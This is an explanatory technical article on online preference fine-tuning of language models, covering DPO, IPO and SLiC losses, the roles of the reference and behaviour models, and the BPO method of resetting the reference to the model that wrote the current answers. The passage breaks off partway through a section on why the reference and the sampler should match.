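# Online preference optimisation close to the behaviour model

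## What are the trained model, the reference model and the behaviour model?

In preference fine-tuning, a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Before this stage, a developer trains the model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. The second step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces the starting model for preference training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of human tastes that are hard to quantify.

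The answers being judged can come from a fixed collection or from recent versions of the model being trained. Using recent versions is called online preference optimisation. Because the model keeps changing, we have to decide which version training should keep it close to, a question that hardly arose with fixed data. One proposal, from 2024, is to keep it close to whichever version wrote the answers it is currently learning from. Stating this proposal exactly requires distinguishing the trained model, the reference model and the behaviour model, which are often identical copies before the first update.

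### From judgements to an objective

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y_w$ (the one the judge preferred) and $y_l$ (the other). Most methods connect such pairs to a numerical score through the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ to

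$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the difference, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

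In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They do not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, whose weights the procedure is updating, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that serves as the yardstick for change. In practice the reference is the starting model, as Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained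 model shifts probability onto answers that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that shift, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the two models closer.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising the trained model when it moves away from the reference model. First, a reward model is accurate only on the kind of answer it was trained on, so a trained model that moves too far will get high scores that are unreliable. Second, the penalty keeps the answers varied, since without it the trained model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

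The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the problem, up to a constant, into minimising the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A KL divergence reaches its minimum when its two arguments are equal, so the best possible model is that reweighted copy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

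Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal model produces the better answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. If an answer has zero probability under the reference model, the optimal model also gives it zero probability, whatever its finite reward.

The obstacle to using this formula is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

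$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. The probability of a human choice can then be written in terms of two language models, without a reward model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained model and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the judges' choices gives a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise on a list of pairs.

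### One margin, three losses

DPO belongs to a family of direct alignment methods, which train on preference pairs with a classification-like loss and no separate reward model in the update. The family shares one quantity, the margin. Let $s(y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the trained model. The margin $m$ is that change for the preferred answer minus the change for the other:

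$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad m=s(y_w)-s(y_l).$$

The margin measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the other than the reference model does. DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are different penalties on it. In the notation of Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}=\max(0,\,1-\beta m).$$

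DPO, IPO and SLiC all push the margin up from zero, but they differ in what happens once it has grown. The figures here assume $\beta=0.1$, the value Xu and colleagues used throughout their experiments. The DPO gradient carries a weight of $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at a margin of 10 but never reaches zero, so DPO keeps widening the margin, though more and more gently. IPO has a target margin of 5, and if the margin exceeds it, the next update brings it back down. SLiC pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 10, then stops.

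The target in IPO addresses a weakness in DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which wins every comparison. Bradley–Terry can represent this certainty only with an infinite reward gap, which no finite $\beta$ can offset, so DPO drives the probability of the winner to 1 however strong the intended pull towards the reference. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 62% for $\beta=1$ and 99.3% for $\beta=0.1$. Such one-sided results can easily arise in real datasets, because most pairs carry a single label, and even an answer that four judges in five would choose may win every comparison in a small sample.

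Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, compared six such losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Picking $\beta$ well mattered more than picking the loss. The losses gave similar curves of quality against KL divergence and reached similar peak quality, though at different values of $\beta$. These values do not transfer directly between papers. Tang and colleagues, for example, write IPO with a target of $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 in the formulas above.

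The SLiC formula is also a later form of the method. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao et al., 2023) originally applied the hinge to the trained model's log-probabilities without a reference model, and kept the model near its starting point with a second term that rewards it for reproducing a target answer. Only the later form therefore has a reference model that could be changed.

### Who wrote the answers?

The behaviour model is the model that wrote $y_w$ and $y_l$. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the behaviour policy is the policy that collected the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the behaviour model its own symbol, $\mu$, separate from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formulas don't specify where the answers came from, and the behaviour model affects training only through the data, by determining which answers the loss is computed on.

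Their paper gives a small example of what can go wrong when the behaviour model $\mu$ differs from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference spreads its probability evenly over three possible answers, but the behaviour model writes only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the trained model's probabilities for those two answers and leaves the third probability unconstrained, so infinitely many models minimise the loss, but only one of them is the optimum of the original objective. If $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce the same set of answers, the minimum is unique. Real language models give nearly every string some probability, so they meet this condition in theory, but ten thousand pairs cover only a tiny part of what either model could write.

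In the original DPO recipe, the reference model is also the behaviour model. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from it, collect labels, and then train. For developers who use a public dataset and cannot obtain the SFT model behind it, the paper recommends fine-tuning a substitute reference on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the unknown behaviour model.

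In later practice, different models have often filled these roles. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, were trained on preferred answers from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, as Lambert reports. In both cases, two models together fill the role of behaviour model, and neither is the reference model.

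### Offline, online and on-policy

Training can be offline, online or on-policy, depending on how often the behaviour model changes. Xu and colleagues call a method offline if it trains on a static dataset collected beforehand, and online if it trains on data sampled from intermediate versions of the model. A method is on-policy only if every answer comes from the current version.

Online training is a wider class than on-policy training because the sampler may lag behind the trained model. One round of sampling answers and labelling them is an annotation phase. Let $F$ be the number of phases in a run of $T$ updates. In the summarisation experiments of Xu and colleagues, $T$ was 625. With $F=1$, the starting model writes all the answers and training is offline. With $F=625$, the current model writes fresh answers for each update and training is on-policy. With $F=2$, sampling happens at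 the beginning and again about halfway, so training is online, but the answers used in the last update come from a model about 312 updates old. Human labelling makes large values of $F$ impractical, so the cases between the extremes are the feasible ones for a developer with human annotators.

Running one prompt through both set-ups shows the difference. Suppose the prompt is a request for a one-sentence summary of a post about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. The figures below are invented. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a whole answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

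In offline training, the starting model generates summary A, with log-probability −40, and summary B, with log-probability −38. The judge prefers A. Before any updates, the trained model, the reference model and the behaviour model are all the starting model, so the margin is 0 and DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. After some updates, the trained model gives A a log-probability of −37 and B −41. A has gained 3 relative to the reference model and B has lost 3, so the margin is 6. The reference model and the behaviour model are still the starting model.

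In online training, the prompt comes up again at update 300, and the current model writes two new summaries, C with log-probability −35 and D with log-probability −36. The judge prefers C. In ordinary online DPO, the reference is still the starting model, which would seldom have written either summary and assigns log-probabilities of −50 to C and −43 to D. The margin is therefore $(-35+50)-(-36+43)=8$ before the model has trained on this pair.

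DPO now weights the pair at 0.31. If the judge had preferred D, the margin would have been −8 and the weight 0.69, so the weight depends on how the model has already moved from the starting model. IPO's target is 5 and the margin is already 8, so its update makes C less likely relative to D, even though the judge has just preferred C. This is intended, because the objective limits how far the trained model may depart from the starting model, and on this pair it has passed that limit. The dispute is over whether the starting model is still the right place to measure from.

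### The trust region

Reinforcement learning met a similar problem earlier. An algorithm collects data with one policy (a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, the model itself) and uses them to estimate whether a changed policy would do better. The estimate is good for small changes and unreliable for large ones, because a very different policy ends up in situations the data never covered. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), made this precise. If $\eta$ is a policy's true performance and $L_{\text{old}}$ the estimate from the old policy's data, then

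$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\cdot\mathrm{KL}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence in any situation and $C$ a constant of the problem. A step that raises the right-hand side above its value at the old policy cannot make the true performance worse. The theoretical value of $C$ permits only tiny steps, so TRPO instead caps the average divergence at a chosen size. The neighbourhood inside the cap is the trust region, and its centre is the policy that collected the data.

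Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became the standard algorithm for RLHF, needs less computation than enforcing a trust region. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) take the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the old policy's, and clip it so that the new policy gains nothing by pushing the ratio outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. After several passes over the data, the new policy becomes the old one and collects the next batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. One task accounts for the negative average, but the ranking is clear. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the denominator of the ratio the behaviour policy, and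 *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as an approximate trust region.

RLHF with PPO thus restrains a language model twice. Clipping limits each update relative to the model that wrote the current batch, and the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. A direct alignment loss has only one reference. In offline training on the starting model's own answers a single reference serves both purposes. In online training it cannot, and according to Xu and colleagues the online methods before theirs left it at the starting model while the data moved on. They propose to make the behaviour model the reference:

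| Set-up | Behaviour model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, on the starting model's answers | starting model | starting model |
| Offline, on other models' answers | those other models | starting model |
| Ordinary online DPO | recent version of the trained model | starting model |
| Proposal of Xu and colleagues | recent version of the trained model | the same recent version |

Under the proposal, summaries C and D begin with a margin of 0, as A and B did. The proposal resembles TRPO less than the shared vocabulary suggests, because TRPO's guarantee concerns the KL divergence in every situation, while a direct alignment loss acts on the margins of the pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that these two kinds of distance rise and fall together near the reference model but not further away. The proposal also removes the only term that tied the model to its starting point,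 so many short steps can take it far from there.

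## Why train a model on preferences about its own recent answers?

Developers began updating the preference data during training before anyone proposed updating the reference model. They did this because of distribution shift: as training changes the model, it stops writing answers like those in a fixed dataset. In the example of the withheld deposit, the judge labelled summary A better than summary B. Once the model mostly writes summaries like C and D, that label is a poor guide to which of those two it should favour. Offline training keeps raising the probability of A relative to B, and the probabilities of C and D change only as a side effect, because every answer depends on the same weights.

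Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish an initial and a gradual shift between the answers in the dataset and those the trained model would write. The initial shift exists before training starts, if another model wrote the dataset. To check for it, they had PaLM 2-S answer prompts that GPT-2 Large had also answered, and computed the probability that GPT-2 Large assigned to each answer. PaLM 2-S's answers got clearly lower probabilities than GPT-2 Large's own, including its rejected ones. The gradual shift appears as the trained model moves away from its starting point, even if the starting model wrote every answer.

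The original DPO recipe avoids the initial shift by sampling a batch of pairs from the starting model before training. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes doing this for a research agent, with about 21,000 pairs, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mixes such a batch with answers from other models. Removing the gradual shift requires generating and labelling new answers during training.

### Online feedback and human ratings

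The method of Guo and colleagues gets those labels from another language model. At each update the current model writes two answers to a prompt, the labelling model picks one, and the trained model takes an ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC step on the pair. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, with labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. The offline runs used the same losses on existing datasets with human labels. Three human raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and picked the best:

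| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

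On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving. The online answers were longer, which raters tend to like, but they also scored higher than offline answers of the same length.

The two runs behind these large differences used different labellers as well as different sources of answers. Human annotators labelled the offline data, while PaLM 2-L labelled the online data. The choice of labeller had a large effect. On summarisation, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1% of automatic comparisons with PaLM 2-L as labeller, 46.7% with PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the trained model. Human raters gave the model trained with PaLM 2-XS labels 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO. Fresh answers with weak labels therefore did no better than old answers with human labels. The experiments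 did not include offline training on PaLM 2-L labels, which would have separated the effect of the labeller from that of fresh answers.

### Five explanations of the gap

Later the same year, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison. The online run's labels came from a preference model trained on the same pairs that the offline run used. Online training therefore had no extra information about human preferences, and no obvious reason to do better.

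Tang and colleagues began with four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold judge, standing in for human raters, and relabelled all the pairs. The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter language model on these pairs with the IPO loss. The online run fitted a separate 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label samples from a second copy of the starting language model as that copy trained on them with the same loss. The gold judge compared each trained model's outputs with those of a strong fixed model, and Tang and colleagues plotted the resulting win rate against the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. Without accounting for KL, one method could look better merely because it had moved further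 from the starting model.

On all four datasets, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on every dataset, and generally did better at equal divergence. The difference was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues fixed the online settings and searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths only for the offline run, so careful tuning of the online run can't explain the difference.

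They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online sampling simply yields a more varied dataset. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. With the pairs in random order, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, though on Chat Arena it came much closer to the online result. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the pairs had to arrive while the model was still close to the version that wrote them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is relevant to how often a developer needs fresh samples.

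Another possible explanation was that the original answers were too poor to learn from. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the finished online model, which had a high win rate, write both answers in every pair, and had the gold judge label them. These labels were better than any the online run had received, but the offline model still improved only slightly on its starting point. IPO's theory predicts an improvement on the model that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the prediction fails because that model's samples cover too narrow a range of answers.

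The evidence only partly supported the third explanation, that online training performs better because its preference model is a better classifier. A language model trained with a direct alignment loss can also classify pairs, using the sign of its margin. The separate preference models reached 70–90% training accuracy, while the offline language models peaked at about 70%. But among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate, and the online models, which wrote the better answers, classified the original pairs slightly worse than chance. The preference model's accuracy also fell as the online answers became less like the pairs it was trained on. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also warns of this problem with weak labellers, saying that online training may fall short unless developers keep updating the labelling model.

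Neither the loss nor the size of the model accounted for the gap. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the preferred answer in each pair, and online training still did better except on Chat Arena. With this loss, though, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so how much the order of the data matters depends partly on the loss. Scaling the trained model up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but didn't close it.

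Data from close to the starting model did help offline training. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from the online model after 800 updates worked better than pairs with one answer from the online model after 800 updates and one after 4,000, although the gold judge labelled both sets. The original pairs were also hard to beat, and they lay close to the starting model because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on them. This is evidence that the behaviour model, which generates the answers, should be near the trained model, at least early in training. It doesn't establish which model the loss should measure from.

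Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute more of the gain to the classifier. They ran a similar gold-judge comparison on Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and three rounds of sampling and labelling beat offline DPO at both sizes. Their separate preference model, which started from the same checkpoint as the language model, was also better at judging new answers than the DPO-trained model was. Their offline method, DP3O, keeps the fixed answers but softens the label on each pair with the preference model's estimate of how likely one answer is to beat the other. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%.

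This finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two studies asked different questions. Tang and colleagues asked whether language models that classify better also write better, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether better labels on old answers produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues' finding suggests that some of the benefit usually credited to fresh answers comes from having a good labeller.

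### Coverage

Theory offers a different account of why a fixed dataset falls short. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse coverage: how readily the model that wrote the data produces the answers that another model might write. They take the case in which the starting model is both the reference model and the behaviour model. Global coverage requires a single constant $C$ such that

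$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ C \qquad \text{for every model } \pi.$$

Local coverage, also called partial coverage, requires the same bound only for models within some KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the reference, and the constant may depend on $\varepsilon$.

Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model writes $y_1$ half the time, $y_2$ half the time and $y_3$ never. If another model always writes $y_3$, the ratio of its probability for that answer to the reference's is 1/0, so global coverage fails. But any model at a finite KL divergence from the reference also never writes $y_3$, and its ratio on the other two answers can't exceed 1/0.5 = 2, so local coverage holds with a constant of 2.

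A very small error can make offline DPO fail here. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be equally good, with a reward of 0, so that the right model leaves both at 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trained model's implied reward for each is too low by 0.01. Each answer then has probability $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is still zero, so the DPO loss is unchanged. No pair contains $y_3$, so nothing in the data can correct the mistake, however bad $y_3$ is. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so the objective that DPO was meant to maximise is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can both fail this way whenever global coverage does not hold.

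Online reinforcement learning avoids this by computing the KL penalty on the model's own samples. In the example, roughly one sample in ten would be $y_3$, and the penalty on it would be unlimited. If the learned rewards stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best model under those rewards has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, so local coverage is enough. The upper bound on the shortfall from the optimum is then proportional to the local constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error. For offline DPO, the bound uses the global constant instead.

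The contrast is less stark for a real language model, which would give $y_3$ some probability. If the reference produced it once in 10,000 times, the global constant would be 10,000. A model within a KL divergence of 1 could produce $y_3$ at most about 16% of the time, for a local constant of about 1,600. That is still large, and Song and colleagues note that the local constant can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. "Online" in their theorem means reinforcement learning against a bounded, learned reward. They leave methods like that of Guo and colleagues to future work, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to online DPO.

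Their practical proposal, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to offline DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}_{\text{fixed, labelled pairs}}+\ \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)}_{\text{fresh, unlabelled samples}}$$

At each update the current model writes some answers, and the penalty lowers the probability of any that are more likely than they were under the reference model. This requires no labels for the answers and no reward model training. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. These figures are averages over three runs, and both HyPO win rates are still below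 published PPO results. The results show that a model's fresh answers can be useful without new judgements about them, which the experiments of Guo and colleagues could not show.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO for a simplified class of models and a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Each round of training moves the model closer to the optimum, so its samples cover the optimum's answers better and the next batch of labels is more informative. The paper proves that online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, while any method restricted to the starting model's samples needs a number at least proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000. Both are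 multiplied by the same coverage constant, which is large when the starting model rarely writes good answers. The proof requires each batch to be large relative to this constant, so online training from such a model also needs many labels.

### The gap in recent models

Recent experiments with larger models still mostly favour online data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Their offline run learned from the starting model's own answers, which removes the initial shift, and the same reward model ranked the answers in both runs, which removes the change of labeller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a fixed model's and corrects for length, the offline run scored 53.2% and the online run 83.1%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark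 of more difficult requests, the scores were 38.2 and 50.4. Some of this gap may come from repetition. There were only 1,000 prompts, so the offline run reused the same pairs about every 31 updates, while the online run had new answers on each pass.

The advantage is not universal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on their own answers or on answers from a public dataset, with one preference model labelling both. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after one round were:

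| Starting model | Before training | Public dataset | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr's result reversed in the second round: after a first round on the public dataset, a second on its own answers took it to 33.3%, against 23.8% for a second on the public data. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has an early stage, when a model needs varied answers, and a later one, when it needs good ones. Limited coverage would lead to a similar pattern, because a weak model rarely writes an answer worth preferring and so can learn little from comparisons among its own answers. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a general limit of online preference training, which can reorder what a model already produces but can't by itself reach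 behaviour the model rarely shows.

Another model's answers are not always a good substitute for a model's own. In the multilingual experiments of *CroCo* (2026), training EuroLLM-9B on answers from aya-3B gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model, much less than training it on its own answers. *CroCo* attributes this to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality, but aya-3B is a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, so quality may have played some part. For a model that already answers reasonably well, its own recent answers are usually better training data, while a weaker model can benefit from starting with another model's answers.

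The main results in favour of online data all come from training with a fixed reference. Guo and colleagues and Tang and colleagues used the starting model as the reference throughout, as did Lanchantin and colleagues in their instruction-following runs, and Kim and colleagues assume a fixed reference in their theory. Lanchantin and colleagues did update the reference in their online mathematics runs, where DPO solved 58.7% of Math500 problems, compared with 53.7% offline. But their offline run kept its reference fixed, so the two runs differ in both data and reference. The gains from online data are a reason to refresh the answers, but they don't show whether updating the reference model helps or hurts.

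## How does a direct alignment loss keep the trained model near the behaviour model?

BPO (online preference optimisation in proximity to the behaviour LLM), the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the reference model whenever it collects new answers and otherwise leaves the DPO, IPO or SLiC formula unchanged. The new reference keeps the trained model near the behaviour model when there are many updates between annotation phases. If every update has its own phase, however, the reference does not restrain the model, and only the size of the gradient step limits how far it moves.

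### The algorithm

A run begins with the SFT model, a set of prompts, an empty dataset and a labeller. The number of updates $T$ and the number of phases $F$ fix the interval between phases, $K=T/F$. Training then goes as follows:

1. At update 0, and every $K$ updates after that, copy the trained model. The copy, $\pi_\beta$, is the behaviour model for this phase. (The subscript is just a name and has nothing to do with the coefficient $\beta$.)
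2. Draw $M$ prompts and have the copy write two answers to each.
3. Have the labeller choose the better answer in each pair, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. At each update, take a batch out of the dataset, compute the loss with the copy as the reference model, and change the trained model's weights by one gradient step.
5. After $K$ updates, go back to step 1.

The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAP}}(x,y_w,y_l,\pi_\theta;\ \pi_\beta),$$

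where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAP}}$ stands for any direct alignment loss and its last argument is the reference model. BPO needs no more memory during the updates than ordinary online DPO, since both keep one frozen model beside the trained one.

Each pair is removed from the dataset once the model has trained on it. Xu and colleagues hold the total number of pairs constant, so a run with more phases collects fewer pairs in each. In their summarisation runs, 625 updates with 16 pairs each use 10,000 pairs. If each phase collects exactly as many pairs as the next $K$ updates need, the dataset is empty when the next phase begins. Any leftover pair would come from an older copy of the model than the current reference, so the behaviour model and reference model would no longer match.

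With $F=1$ the copying happens only once, and BPO is identical to offline training on the starting model's own answers.

### What a reset does to the gradient

Replacing the reference model with a copy of the current trained model is a reference reset. To see its effect on an update, start with the gradient of the margin. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out:

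$$\nabla m=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

For any given pair, all three losses move the weights along this one line. The reference affects only the number that multiplies $\nabla m$. That number determines how hard the update pushes the margin up, or, if it is negative, down:

$$\text{DPO: }\ \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad \text{IPO: }\ \frac{1}{\beta}-2m,\qquad \text{SLiC: }\ \beta\ \text{ if } m<\frac{1}{\beta},\ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

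Suppose the trained model has built up a margin of 20 over the starting model on one pair, with $\beta=0.1$. If the starting model is the reference, DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. Resetting the reference to the trained model reduces the margin to 0 and raises the weight to 0.5, about four times as high, although neither the trained model nor the label has changed. The reset also reverses the direction of IPO's update, because its target is a margin of 5. The update narrows the margin before the reset and widens it afterwards. SLiC stops updating on the pair once the margin reaches 10, and starts again after the reset.

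| Push on the margin, $\beta=0.1$ | Margin −20 | Margin 0 (just after a reset) | Margin 8 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| IPO | 50 | 10 | −6 | −30 |
| SLiC | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rows use different scales. An optimiser such as Adam adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient, which cancels most of a constant factor, so the relevant comparison is within each row, from left to right.

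The column for −20 describes a pair whose label contradicts what the model has learned. With a fixed reference, DPO and IPO weight such pairs most heavily, which is how they correct a model that has moved too far in one direction. A reset removes this emphasis, so immediately afterwards a label that contradicts earlier training counts exactly as much as one that agrees with it.

The restraint returns as the phase goes on. In a run of 600 updates with two phases, the second phase starts at update 300, the point at which the model in the earlier example wrote summaries C and D. Under BPO the pair starts with a margin of 0 instead of 8. Suppose training reaches the pair only late in the phase, after updates on other pairs have moved the model's log-probabilities to −33 for C and −38 for D. The margin over the behaviour model is $(-33+35)-(-38+36)=4$, and the margin over the starting model is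 $(-33+50)-(-38+43)=12$. They still differ by 8, because the behaviour model and the starting model are both frozen. In general,

$$m_{\text{start}}=m_{\beta}+c,$$

where $m_\beta$ is the margin over the behaviour model and $c$ is the behaviour model's own margin over the starting model on that pair. Changing the reference therefore subtracts a constant from each pair's margin, and the constant differs from pair to pair.

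With the starting model as reference, the pair's margin is 12, and IPO would reduce it towards 5, undoing part of the first phase's training. The margin is only 4 when the behaviour model is the reference, so IPO increases it slightly and pushes it back down if it passes 5. Each phase therefore has its own target margin, measured from the model at the start of that phase.

### Why the reference and the sampler should match

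IPO's allowance of 5 applies only to the margins of the sampled pairs. How well these margins represent the model's whole distribution over answers depends on which model generated the pairs.

In their comparison of losses, Tang and colleagues write each loss as a function $f(\beta m)$ and expand it for small margins:

$$f(\beta m)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta m+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2m^2.$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the middle term makes the trained model favour preferred answers. The last term penalises the squared margin, which keeps the trained model close to the reference. Swapping the labels on a pair changes the sign of $m$ but not $m^2$, so this penalty depends only on which answers the behaviour model wrote, not on the labels.

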